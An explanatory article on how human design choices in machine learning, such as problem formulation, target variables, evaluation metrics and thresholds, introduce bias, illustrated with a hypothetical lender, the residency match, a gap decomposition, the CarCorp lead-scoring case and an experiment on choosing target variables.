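# How Design Choices Introduce Bias in Machine Learning: Tasks, Targets, Objectives, Metrics and Architectures

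## How a machine learning system is specified, and what counts as bias

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To predict which loans will be repaid, for instance, a programmer collects records of past loans and runs a procedure, called training, that searches for a formula linking what the lender knew about each borrower to whether the borrower repaid. This formula is called a model. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use models to rank and sort people, and researchers have documented many cases in which the models treat some groups worse than others.

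Bias in a machine learning system is usually blamed on the data, often correctly, because a model trained on a prejudiced history can repeat it. But Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that "biased data" covers too many different problems to help anyone fix them, and that some of the problems don't start in the data. People decide what a system is for, what it should predict, which mistakes matter and how to tell whether it works. Those decisions can favour some people over others even when the records are accurate and the code has no bugs.

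### From a goal to a decision

A hypothetical American online lender makes personal loans of a few thousand dollars. Its executives set the goal, which for a commercial lender is usually profit. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) catalogues the choices behind the kind of system such a lender might use. It points out that someone who rejects the goal won't accept a model that serves it well, however well the model does on mathematical tests of fairness.

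Nobody can train a model on "profit" in general, so product managers and data scientists turn the goal into the task of estimating, from an application form, the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. In this step, called problem formulation, the lender also chooses a population and a set of possible actions. The population is the people who apply, which leaves out anyone the lender's advertising never reached. The only actions are to grant or refuse the loan, and improving the model later won't add another option, such as a longer loan at a lower rate.

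Next the data scientists choose the target variable, or label, which is the recorded quantity the model has to predict. "Default" could mean ninety days without a payment, or it could mean that the lender has written off the debt, and the choice depends a good deal on what the lender's database contains. The lender wants to know an applicant's creditworthiness, but this is a construct, something that cannot be observed directly. The record of default therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. The record is also incomplete, because the lender knows how its past borrowers behaved but not how the people it turned away would have behaved.

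The inputs are the facts about each applicant that the model may use, such as income, existing debts and payment history. Data scientists propose them, and the company's lawyers remove some. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids American lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other traits. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) explain in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that the act's rules mostly forbid lenders from asking about these traits, with mortgages as the main exception. Lenders may ask to test themselves for discrimination, but few do, so the invented company probably doesn't know how its model treats different races.

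Engineers choose the model's architecture, or structure, which limits what patterns the model can learn and how easily. One option is a points system that adds up a few whole numbers, so a loan officer can follow the calculation and notice an unreasonable answer. Another is a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, too many for anyone to check by eye. Engineers usually also choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training and that training is meant to minimise. Quite often they use their software's default.

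The trained model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, an estimated chance of default. Credit-risk managers then set the decision threshold, the score above which the company refuses the loan. Say they set it at 0.2. The data science team, sometimes with managers present, picks the evaluation metric, the measure the company uses to compare candidate models and decide whether the best one is good enough.

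The last stage is use, when operations managers decide whether a high score means automatic refusal or goes to a loan officer who may overrule it. Loan officers may then interpret the score in ways nobody planned for, as Suresh and Guttag say judges may do with defendants' risk scores. So the people who build the model control only the middle of this chain. Mitchell and colleagues note that much technical work on fairness takes the goal, the population and the list of actions as given.

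### Counting the errors

Suppose the lender tests its model on 100 past applicants who all received loans, so the lender knows which of them defaulted. Twenty defaulted. The model flags 25 of the 100 as bad risks, and 15 of those 25 defaulted.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of good payers whom the model wrongly flags (10 out of 80, or 12.5%). The false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom it misses (5 out of 20, or 25%). Precision is the share of flagged people who do default (15 out of 25, or 60%). Because the denominators differ, the same ten wrongly flagged people make up 12.5% of good payers but 40% of those flagged, so two people can disagree about how bad the model is while both citing correct figures.

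"Positive" here means "predicted to default", but not everyone uses it that way. In their textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that work on loan default commonly calls the bad outcome positive, which inverts the meaning of the two errors and causes a lot of confusion. A good applicant turned away by this lender is a false positive, whereas in hiring the same mistake is called a false negative. Mitchell and colleagues code repayment as the positive outcome, so they would also call the same ten people false negatives.

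A base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. For all 100 applicants, it is 20%. If the applicants belong to two ethnic groups of 50, and 13 default in the first and 7 in the second, the groups' base rates are 26% and 14%.

Calibration concerns the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. Suppose the lender gives a score of 0.1 to ten people in the first group and forty in the second, and one of the ten and four of the forty default. The default rate at that score is then 10% in both groups. The textbook's slightly stricter definition also requires the default rate to equal the score, as it does here. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and every group a, where Y = 1 stands for default, R for the score and A for the group.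 Calibration describes averages over many people, so 0.1 isn't necessarily the true probability of default for any particular applicant. Calibrated scores also generally give unequal error rates when base rates differ between groups.

### Three meanings of "bias"

"Bias" had a settled technical meaning in machine learning before reporters began writing about sexist algorithms. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020), a taxonomy of the word's meanings, describes the technical sense as totally different, at least on the surface, from the one in the news. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) propose defining bias as deviation from a standard, which covers both senses. The same thing can deviate from one standard while meeting another. According to figures they cite, women make up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both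 professions deviate from the gender make-up of the population, but judging whether either deviation is morally objectionable requires a moral standard and more facts.

Statistical bias is systematic error in an estimate, meaning error in a consistent direction that doesn't average out as cases accumulate. If applicants whose scores average 0.15 default at a rate of 20%, the lender's scores are biased downwards. Mitchell and colleagues give an example of bias in the other direction, in which some immigrant communities have historically borrowed and repaid through informal networks, so bank records understate how reliably their members pay. More records of the same kind would not correct this. Statisticians sometimes accept statistical bias on purpose. A lender with few records might pull every estimate towards the overall average, which introduces a systematic error but makes the scores vary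 less with each new batch of data. Danks and London suspect that most bias arising from the algorithm itself is deliberate in this way.

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that any learner needs to generalise. Countless formulas fit a hundred past loans, including one that memorises all hundred and can't make a prediction for a new applicant, so the learner needs assumptions beyond the data to choose among them. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) describes this form of bias as unavoidable and illustrates it with a straight line, y = Ax + B. If the true relationship is a curve such as y = x², the line will be wrong however much data one collects. If default risk barely changes with debt until debts get large and then rises sharply, a straight line fitted to these applicants will tend to overestimate the risk for people with middling debts and underestimate it for people with the smallest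 or largest debts.

In that example, a bad inductive bias produced statistical bias, which a good inductive bias can reduce. In the simple model of learning in *How to Shift Bias*, an assumption held at full strength gives no statistical bias if it is correct and the most possible if it is wrong. A learner with no such assumption makes a small systematic error, and its guesses vary widely. Statistical bias can also lead to unfairness. If the people with middling debts come mostly from one ethnic group, using the straight line means that group in particular is overcharged or refused. Stinson (2025) argues more generally in *Fuck the Algorithm* that morally important bias can result from statistical bias.

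Most people use "bias" to mean unfair bias, and the standard definition of it comes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair when it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Discrimination must be both systematic and unfair to count as bias, and their examples include cases that meet only one condition.

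An automated credit advisor that turns down people with consistently poor payment records isn't biased, because it discriminates systematically but on reasonable grounds. An advisor that gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames is biased. If a random glitch corrupts a single credit file, which happens to belong to an applicant with an ethnic surname, the result is unfair to that applicant, but it could have happened to anybody, so the system is unreliable rather than biased. During the 1991 Gulf War, an error in the Patriot missile's timekeeping made its tracking of incoming Scud missiles worse the longer it ran. Friedman and Nissenbaum trace the deaths of at least 28 Americans at Dhahran to this error, but they don't count it as bias because, although it was systematic, it did not treat anyone unfairly relative to anyone else.

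The definition doesn't mention intent, so it can be applied to software. Their classification of biases as preexisting, technical or emergent builds on it. The definition is hard to apply because somebody has to decide which grounds are unreasonable or inappropriate.

### Unbiased in one sense, biased in another

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to turn away black applicants without looking at race. It scores people by zip code and ignores everything else it knows about them. The invented lender could do the same with its 100 applicants, half of whom live on the east side of town and half on the west.

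| | Score | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| East side | 0.3 | 40 applicants, 12 default | 10 applicants, 3 default |
| West side | 0.1 | 10 applicants, 1 defaults | 40 applicants, 4 default |

The scores are calibrated because, on each side of town, the default rate equals the score in both groups. The average score within each group therefore equals that group's default rate, so the scores meet the statistical standard. But when the lender applies its threshold of 0.2, it refuses everyone on the east side, which is 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Of the 40 people it refuses in the first group, 28 would have repaid, and the lender could have identified many of them from the payment histories it chose not to use.

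Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the old and illegal practice of refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods because of who lived there. They add that a bank like the one in their example gives up profit by turning good customers away. A careless design team could produce the same table without any ill will. The discrimination is plainly systematic by Friedman and Nissenbaum's test, and its grounds look unreasonable because the lender judged people by address when it had their own records. That judgement would be less obvious if the lender had known only applicants' addresses.

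Statistical bias can also be deliberate. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on the type. If old bankruptcies still predict default, a model without that information will underestimate those applicants' risk of default on average. Mitchell and colleagues describe leaving out old bankruptcies as a decision about how a person ought to be evaluated, which has little to do with accuracy. Danks and London go further and suggest that designers might deliberately train a system on data that misdescribe the present population, if the system shouldn't help preserve the present state of affairs.

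The sources disagree about whether accurate records can be called biased or unfair. Suppose the base rates of 26% and 14% are real, and that the gap exists because the first group has long had worse pay. Mitchell and colleagues would call such data free of statistical bias but not of normative bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel think it misleading to call an algorithm or its data unfair for accurately identifying a real pattern, though they agree that past discrimination helps to create such patterns and that governments may well want to change them. Both sides can accept every number in the table and still disagree about what a lender owes to people whose higher risk has an unjust history.

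A normative assumption is a premise about what is good, fair or important, as opposed to what is the case. Loan records could refute the factual claim that one applicant in five defaults, but they can't settle the normative question of whether a bankruptcy should stop counting against someone after ten years. Some normative assumptions are easy to miss because they look like arithmetic. Standard measures of error count every wrongful refusal as equally bad, yet Mitchell and colleagues observe that losing a loan for an education is likely to affect a life very differently from losing one for a vacation home. A team that chooses between two models by their false positive rates is treating those losses as equal, perhaps without noticing.

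## Classifications of where bias enters

Researchers classify sources of bias partly to identify which decision to change before anyone collects data that won't help. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a medical researcher whose heart-attack detector misses more cases in women than in men. She retrains the model with more records of women who had heart attacks, and it improves. Her co-worker has a model for hiring lab technicians that rarely rates women as suitable. He also adds more records of women, but his model doesn't improve because it learns from human assessors' ratings, and the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones.

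### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum examined 17 computer systems for their 1996 paper and sorted the biases they found by origin. Preexisting bias is present in society or in the software's designers before the system exists, and the designers may not know they have it. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools or from the way designers turn a problem into a program. Emergent bias appears after the design is finished, when society changes or when the system gets users its designers didn't expect, such as people who can't read its written instructions.

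Stinson calls the technical category a hodge-podge. It includes screens too small to show every option, badly used random number generators, and what Friedman and Nissenbaum call the "formalization of human constructs", which means putting judgements or intuitions into terms a computer can process. Their example is a legal program that advises defendants on plea bargains as though the law needed no interpretation. The invented lender does something similar when it replaces creditworthiness with a record of ninety days without a payment. Much of what people now dispute about machine learning therefore falls into this one subdivision of the technical category.

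Friedman and Nissenbaum applied their classification to the National Resident Matching Program, the clearinghouse that assigns American medical graduates to their first hospital jobs. Graduates and hospitals submit lists ranking each other, and an algorithm pairs them. The order in which the algorithm processed the lists favoured the hospitals when their preferences conflicted with the graduates'.

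| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | City Hospital | Lakeside Hospital |
| Ben | Lakeside Hospital | City Hospital |
| City Hospital | Ben | Ana |
| Lakeside Hospital | Ana | Ben |

If the hospitals make the offers, City picks Ben and Lakeside picks Ana. Each graduate has only one offer and takes it, so both hospitals get their first choice and both graduates get their second. If the graduates propose instead, Ana goes to City and Ben goes to Lakeside, so the graduates get their first choice and the hospitals get their second. Both results are stable, meaning that no graduate and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got. The preference lists don't favour either result, so the designer determines the result by choosing who proposes.

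This bias could arguably fit any of the three categories. Roth and Peranson (1997) report in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm* that defenders of the program tended to think the algorithm had evolved from the traditional way of recruiting, in which hospitals made offers to applicants. On that account, the bias is preexisting. But a programmer has to start with one list or the other, and might start with the hospitals' without realising that the order matters, which would make the bias technical. The bias could even be called emergent, because a procedure designed for people who apply alone serves doctors worse as more of them marry each other and need two related jobs. Choosing among the labels requires knowing what the designers knew and wanted, which nobody can learn from the matches.

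The program changed its algorithm after an exchange in the journal *Academic Medicine* made the dispute public in 1995. Groups including the American Medical Student Association demanded a new algorithm or at least more accurate advice for applicants. The program asked Roth, an economist, and Peranson, who worked for a matching company, to study the question. They found that the old algorithm was a hybrid in which mostly the hospitals proposed. They designed one in which the applicants propose, and ran it on the real lists from 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Of the more than 20,000 applicants a year, fewer than one in a thousand would have got a different job, and most of those would have done better. The program's board voted in May 1997 to use the new algorithm from 1998.

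The effect is so small largely because nobody can interview everywhere. Roth and Peranson simulated simpler markets in which more than 10,000 applicants each ranked 15 hospitals, and fewer than 0.1% got a different job when the other side proposed, even though the simulated preferences were unrelated to one another. In a market of about 100 jobs where applicants ranked no more than ten hospitals, the figure was about 2%. Because the simulated applicants' preferences are known, these results can't be explained by applicants adjusting their lists to suit the old algorithm, which could have hidden its effect in the real data. The critics were right about the direction of the bias, but on this evidence it kept very few people from getting a better job, which classifying it as technical or preexisting would not have shown.

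Stinson gives another case that is hard to classify. Street Bump was a smartphone app that detected and reported bumps during car rides so that a city could decide which roads to repair. Richer neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so the app failed to make the allocation of repairs fairer. There is a case for each of the three labels, because phone ownership was already unequal, the app depended on technology found only in certain phones, and the designers had misjudged their users.

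The labels conflate where in the system a bias sits with who, if anyone, is to blame for it, and Stinson proposes treating these as separate questions. School boards in the Toronto area used alphabetical order to assign children to online classes in 2020, and then couldn't hire teachers fast enough. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. The bias clearly lies in using alphabetical order to hand out something scarce. Whether the officials should have foreseen the delay is much harder to say, and Stinson leaves it as a grey area. The same separation helps with the residency match, where one can locate the bias in the order of proposals without knowing what the designers intended.

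### Seven biases along the pipeline

Suresh and Guttag classify biases by the stage at which they enter, from data collection to the model's use. The examples in the right-hand column apply their definitions to the invented lender.

| Bias | How it arises | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The world as it is or was leads even a model with perfect data to harmful results | Past discrimination lowered one group's pay, so its members really do default more |
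| Representation | The sample has too few of some of the people the model will be used on | Most records come from cities, and the model does badly on farmers |
| Measurement | The inputs or labels are poor proxies, or people record them differently for different groups | One branch logs late payments more strictly than the others |
| Aggregation | One model serves groups for whom the same fact means different things | Irregular income is a warning sign in an office worker and normal in a fruit picker |
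| Learning | Modelling choices widen gaps in performance | A model kept small for speed handles common kinds of borrower best |
| Evaluation | The test data don't represent the people the model will be used on | The team tests the model on an old public dataset with few young borrowers |
| Deployment | People use the model for something other than the problem it was meant to solve | A landlord buys the scores to choose tenants |

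The framework began with five categories and later had six, apparently because deployment bias was added. The 2021 version added the last category, learning bias. This category covers harm that comes from the training objective or the model itself, which matters in the dispute over whether bias is only a data problem.

The definition of historical bias also changed. In the six-category version, Suresh and Guttag described it as a misalignment between the world as it is and the values or objectives a model should carry. Their example was an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Results with 5% women would have been accurate, but Google changed its search to show a higher proportion. Somebody had to decide that accuracy was the wrong aim, and that decision is easier to notice under the older definition than under the newer one, which refers only to harmful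 outcomes.

The scheme is most useful for predicting which repairs will fail. Suresh and Guttag represent the pipeline as a chain of functions that covers sampling, measurement, learning, evaluation and the final decision. Repairing one function doesn't change the others. Collecting more records changes the sampling but not the measurement, which is why the co-worker's hiring model didn't improve. Similarly, a better label does little for a group that hardly appears in the records. The categories aren't mutually exclusive, as Suresh and Guttag note, so a team may have to repair several functions at once.

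The scheme omits the choice of purpose. Its pipeline starts with data collection, after somebody has decided what the data are for. The choice of a label appears under measurement bias, but only as a question of how well the label reflects a construct the team has already chosen. Deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem a model was intended to solve and the way people use it, a definition that assumes the problem was worth solving. Suresh and Guttag do mention that understanding the sources of harm can inform a decision not to deploy a system, but by then the team has usually built it.

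Stinson starts one stage earlier, with problem selection, and cites researchers who tried to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Stinson objects that links between faces and convictions probably reflect bias in the justice system, so the project adopts the perspective of the police from the start. A larger and more varied set of photographs would not have answered this objection.

### An equation for the gap between groups

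Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, try to measure how much each stage contributes to bias, which a list of stages can't show. They focus on lawsuits in which a court sees that a firm hires fewer people from one group and has to decide what caused the difference. In an appendix, they argue that the gap in an algorithm's scores is the sum of the gap that already exists between the groups and three amounts added by the algorithm's design.

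Their notation takes a little patience. Let x be a complete description of an applicant, and f(x) the applicant's true productivity. A share p(x) of the advantaged group fits the description x, and a share q(x) of the disadvantaged group. For any way v of scoring people, the gap between the groups' average scores is

D(v) = Σ [p(x) − q(x)] v(x),

where the sum runs over all descriptions. D(f) is therefore the real gap in productivity, which Kleinberg and colleagues call structural disadvantage.

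The designer can't use f or x and puts three substitutes in their place. The first is g, the outcome the firm decides to count as productivity. The second is r(x), the part of the description that the firm has on file, together with a function h that turns it into a score, written h∘r. The third is t, the estimate of h that the firm gets from its training data, so the finished model is t∘r. Then

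D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)].

Each bracket subtracts what the term before it added, so everything on the right cancels except D(t∘r), and the equation holds for any functions. The first bracket is the change due to the outcome measure, the second is the change due to the inputs, and the third is the change due to training.

Suppose a firm scores applicants for sales jobs on a 100-point scale, and the advantaged group's real productivity is 5 points higher on average. The firm measures productivity by first-year revenue. Managers have tended to give the advantaged group the richer territories, so the gap in revenue is 12 points. Some of that revenue comes from family contacts, which the application form doesn't ask about, so the best prediction from the form has a gap of only 10 points. The firm has few records of the disadvantaged group, most of them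 from years under a hostile manager, and the model it trains on its records has a gap of 13 points.

| Scoring | Gap in points | Change |
|---|---|---|
| True productivity, f | 5 | |
| First-year revenue, g | 12 | +7 from the outcome measure |
| Best prediction from the form, h∘r | 10 | −2 from the inputs |
| Trained model, t∘r | 13 | +3 from training |

The final gap is 5 + 7 − 2 + 3 = 13 points, and more than half of it comes from the decision to count revenue. If the firm also asked about family contacts on its form, it would predict revenue better, and an engineer who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement. But the gap would grow to 15 points, assuming the effect of training stayed the same.

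Nobody at the firm can fill in the top row of the table, because, as Kleinberg and colleagues state, the designer has no access to f. Without f, the firm can at best measure the 12-point gap in revenue, but can't split it into 5 points of real difference and 7 of distortion. Its lawyers could argue that all 12 points are real, and a rejected applicant could argue that none are, but neither could use the equation to prove it.

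The other rows are also difficult. The firm knows the revenue only of people it hired, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the selective labels problem. They imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only when they interview badly. If interviews help predict job performance, a model trained on his staff will underrate women who apply later, and there may be no record of the interviews to show why.

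Two outcome measures can still be compared with each other. If the gap is 12 points in revenue but 6 in customer ratings, switching to ratings reduces the outcome measure's contribution by 6 points, whatever the true gap is, because D(f) cancels in the subtraction. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that people who sue a firm ask for such comparisons. The result shows how much the choice of measure matters, but not which measure is closer to the truth.

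The equation also compares only group averages. If everyone in one group scores 50, while half of an equally large group score 30 and half score 70, the gap is zero, yet a firm that hires the top quarter of applicants will hire only from the second group. The last bracket covers everything about training, so it doesn't separate a skewed sample from a badly chosen loss function or an architecture that can't represent the right pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues count these as one source, which is more useful to a court than to an engineer who has to repair the model.

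### Removing one bias and creating another

People can dispute the standard of fairness applied to that table as well as the value of f. Someone who thinks a fair firm would score both groups equally would count all 13 points as bias, while someone who thinks it should reproduce the real gap would count 8. Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard, which makes this kind of disagreement explicit. In their example, a self-driving car trained on the roads of Pittsburgh may be unbiased by the standard of Pittsburgh's traffic but badly biased by that of the whole United States.

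The standard may be statistical, moral or legal, and a designer can't always meet all three. Danks and London describe a forced choice between legal bias and statistical bias when the law forbids using a fact that helps predict the outcome. Leaving out old bankruptcies, for example, creates statistical bias.

Kleinberg and colleagues give an example from college admissions in which teachers write weaker letters of recommendation for black students than the students deserve. A model without data on race treats the letters as accurate and underestimates those students. If race is included, the model may learn that black students get better college grades than their letters would suggest and correct for the difference, but only by using information that discrimination law is usually meant to keep out of decisions.

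They also report a simulation that used a survey of American students (4,274 white and 469 black) who had gone on to four-year colleges. For any given level of academic performance in the admitted class, the model that used race as an input let the college admit substantially more black students than the model that didn't. The survey has college grades only for people whom some college admitted, so the selective labels problem applies to this result too.

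Sometimes the legal and moral standards are themselves unclear. Danks and London imagine a trait that predicts job performance and that nobody would object to using, but that is hard to measure and correlated with gender. They don't claim to know whether an employer may use gender as a stand-in for it. In another of their examples, a self-driving car can be designed to protect its passengers first or to treat all lives equally, and either design will look biased to someone who holds the other view.

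Biases can also offset one another. If a team knows how its data are skewed and can't collect better data, it may be able to skew the algorithm in the opposite direction, so that the system as a whole is statistically unbiased even though neither part is. A team that later looked for bias in each part separately might remove only the correction and make the whole system worse.

Under this approach, anyone who calls a system biased must name the standard it deviates from. The approach gives little help in choosing that standard, and Danks and London accept that technology alone can't settle the choice. It also makes "biased" a weaker accusation than most people intend, because every system deviates from some standard.

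### How far the terms still disagree

Later work has added terms without settling on a common set. In 2022 the American standards agency NIST published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, which divides bias into systemic, statistical and human. Systemic bias comes from institutions whose practices disadvantage certain groups. Human bias comes from how people fill gaps in their knowledge, for example by suspecting someone because of the neighbourhood they live in. In its announcement, NIST illustrated the scheme with an iceberg that has statistical bias above the water and the other two below. Friedman and Nissenbaum would probably have classified most systemic and human bias as preexisting.

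Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, measured the spread of meanings on a larger scale. They collected 6,520 articles on AI and bias published after 2000 and used a program to group the abstracts by shared words. They arranged the resulting 18 topics under four themes: algorithms, particular applications, data, and social and ethical questions. Some researchers treated bias as a harm to prevent and others as a statistical parameter to tune. Some of this variation exists only because "bias" has several unrelated senses, and grouping by vocabulary can't separate that from real disagreement. The variation does suggest that two engineers who both promise to "reduce bias" may have quite different plans.

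Researchers classify even the same harm differently. One example is the American hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their health needs. Friedman and Nissenbaum would probably classify its bias as a formalization of a human construct, Suresh and Guttag as measurement bias, and Kleinberg and colleagues as an effect of the outcome measure. Danks and London might call it interpretation bias, their term for a mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its users need.

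Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025), in *Bias by Design?*, met this problem when looking for bias in a Spanish project on diseases of old age. In the project's study of hearing loss, the standard list of occupations had no entry for homemakers. After the researchers added one, it applied to 35% of the women and none of the men. They classed this as a labelling fault, under measurement bias, although one could as easily blame the social habit of not counting housework as an occupation. They classed gender bias as historical, but said it could also be a measurement bias if researchers inferred gender from a subjective score.

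Arias-Duart and colleagues also compared nine published classifications stage by stage. All nine cover data, modelling and use in some form, but only five include an earlier stage for formulating the problem. A team that used one of the other four as a checklist could complete it without asking whether the system was a good idea. Arias-Duart and colleagues place Suresh and Guttag's classification among those four, though they borrowed its three data categories to sort problems of design as well as of data collection.

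## Deciding what the system is for

Researchers have paid less attention to how people choose a problem for machine learning than to how they solve it. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) sorted fairness research by stage of development and found that most of it concerned the statistical model and little concerned problem formulation. The paper also describes a class exercise with 37 students who had each taken at least one machine learning course. After a lecture on how choices at each stage can cause harm, groups of students had to describe a predictive task in a field such as finance or policing. In the group working on organ transplants, some students wrote that the model would decide who should receive an organ, while others wrote that it would predict who would receive one at a given hospital. A model trained for the second task learns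 to reproduce the hospital's usual decisions, including any unfair ones.

### How "lead quality" became a credit score

Companies also struggle with this step. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) is based on six months that one of the two researchers spent working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company in 2017, and on more than 50 interviews with staff. It describes a project at one of the company's subsidiaries, under the pseudonym CarCorp, which collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or a short credit history. CarCorp sold these "leads" to car dealers, who decided whom to finance. A project manager wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

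Nobody had defined lead quality. Some staff thought it depended on a person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead was one that brought the dealer business, and narrowed this to how likely the person was to get finance. Since each dealer had its own way of approving loans, a good lead became someone whom a particular dealer would finance. The data scientists' task was now to match people with dealers.

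To do that, they needed records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it which leads they had approved, and dealers had little reason to. The data scientists advised the firm to start collecting this information. In the meantime, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

They settled on credit scores, which the business analysts knew mattered a lot to dealers. CarCorp couldn't get exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, but other companies had supplied approximate ranges for about 100,000 people, roughly 10% of its leads. If a model could predict the ranges for the other 90%, they could define a good lead as someone with a high score.

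The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. One supplier might put a person in the range 476–525 and another in 451–500, so the data scientist couldn't use the ranges directly as labels. The analysts then said that, based on market research and word of mouth, a score above 500 seemed to greatly improve a person's chances of approval. The data scientist could therefore ignore most of the overlaps and sort people into two classes, above and below 500.

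Too many people had credit scores between 476 and 525, on both sides of the new line, and the best models for separating them did slightly better than chance. Free tax data by zip code didn't help. The team couldn't tell whether commercial data would help without buying it, which they didn't do, and the firm halted the project two months later. One analyst blamed the difficulty of telling people with bad credit apart, since they might have gambled, divorced or lost a steady income. He was by then explaining why the firm couldn't predict credit scores, and no longer addressed what made a good lead.

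Every version of the task served CarCorp and the dealers who paid it, but they would have treated borrowers differently. With matching, a person could go to the dealer most likely to say yes. With the 500 rule, people below the line might never reach a dealer, even if some dealers had financed people like them before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, because a model trained on dealers' past decisions would reproduce their prejudices, whereas the 500 rule might send dealers people they had previously overlooked. The choice may depend on whether one cares more about giving borrowers as many chances as possible or about limiting the effect of dealers' prejudices.

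Nobody at the firm explicitly debated this. The threshold of 500 would have determined who got an introduction to a lender, and the team liked it partly because it meant a data scientist didn't have to reconcile overlapping ranges. The project never went into use, so claims about its effects on borrowers are reasoned predictions, not measurements. It was also a single project at one company, although Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in other projects there.

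### Financial-aid leveraging

CarCorp's staff couldn't turn an ordinary commercial goal into a workable task. In American college admissions, the task is workable, but people object to the goal. In a practice called financial-aid leveraging, a college predicts how much each applicant is willing to pay and how large a discount would win them over from a competitor. It then offers aid where it expects the best return.

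Passi and Barocas quote an example from the journalist Matthew Quirk. A college could give one needy student a $20,000 scholarship that covers full tuition, or split the money into four $5,000 scholarships for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four students would each pay the remaining $15,000, so the college would collect $60,000 a year, or $240,000 over four years. According to Passi and Barocas, such strategies have increased support for wealthier applicants at the expense of equally qualified but poorer ones.

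More accurate predictions wouldn't solve this problem and would probably make it worse, because the college would waste fewer discounts on rich students who were coming anyway. Predicting equally well for rich and poor applicants wouldn't help either. The college could defend itself by spending the $240,000 on other poor students, but Quirk describes colleges using such money to attract more rich students, or gifted ones who improve the college's reputation.

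Two writers on the ethics of data mining disagree about what is at fault. Jack Cook blames the goal, pointing out that the college would have gotten different results if it had looked for the most diverse class that could reach a certain graduation rate. Peter Danielson puts more of the responsibility on data mining, which he thinks increasingly shapes how colleges recruit. Passi and Barocas think they could both be right, since the technology may lead people to ask questions they would do better not to ask. They add that both accounts leave out the work in between, when staff decide what counts as a good student and how much money diversity is worth.

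### Drifting towards targets that are easier to predict

CarCorp changed its target over several months, partly because of the data it happened to have. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) ran a controlled experiment to test whether people drift towards easy targets when software trains models for them almost instantly. The 48 participants studied science, engineering or related subjects and had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. Each played a data scientist at a university during the COVID-19 pandemic. One task was to find students with mental health problems so that the university could offer them therapy. The other was to find students whose academic performance had dropped so that it could offer them tutoring.

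There was no direct record of who needed help. For each task, participants had ten yes-or-no answers from a student survey and could use one as the target or join two with "or", which gave 55 candidates (ten single answers and 45 pairs). For mental health, the answers ranged from frequent worry about one's mental health to frequent handwashing. After a participant picked a candidate, the software trained a model and reported its sensitivity, the share of people meeting the target whom the model found. Guo and colleagues asked participants to consider both sensitivity and relevance to the goal, but didn't tell them how much weight to give each.

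Each participant used two of four interfaces, one per task. The basic interface gave no recommendations. Another ranked the candidates by relevance, and a third by sensitivity. The fourth combined both measures and listed first the candidates that no other candidate beat on both. To score relevance, the software used a language model to compare each candidate's wording with the goal's.

Participants who had no recommendations started with highly relevant targets, then gradually moved to less relevant ones that gave better sensitivity. Both they and the participants who saw the ranking by sensitivity ended up with much less relevant targets than those who saw relevance scores. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. A value of 0.8 is conventionally large.

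| Comparison of final choices | Gap in relevance, scored by the language model | Gap in relevance, scored from participants' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Combined ranking over sensitivity ranking | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| Relevance ranking over sensitivity ranking | 1.33 | 0.78 |
| Combined ranking over no recommendations | 1.16 | 0.75 (p = 0.066) |
| Relevance ranking over no recommendations | 1.14 | Not reported |

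The gain in relevance came with a loss of sensitivity. Models chosen with the combined ranking were less sensitive than those chosen without recommendations (g = 0.84) or with the sensitivity ranking (g = 1.13). Participants didn't seem to notice this shift. They typically described their final choice as "moderately relevant", whichever interface they had used.

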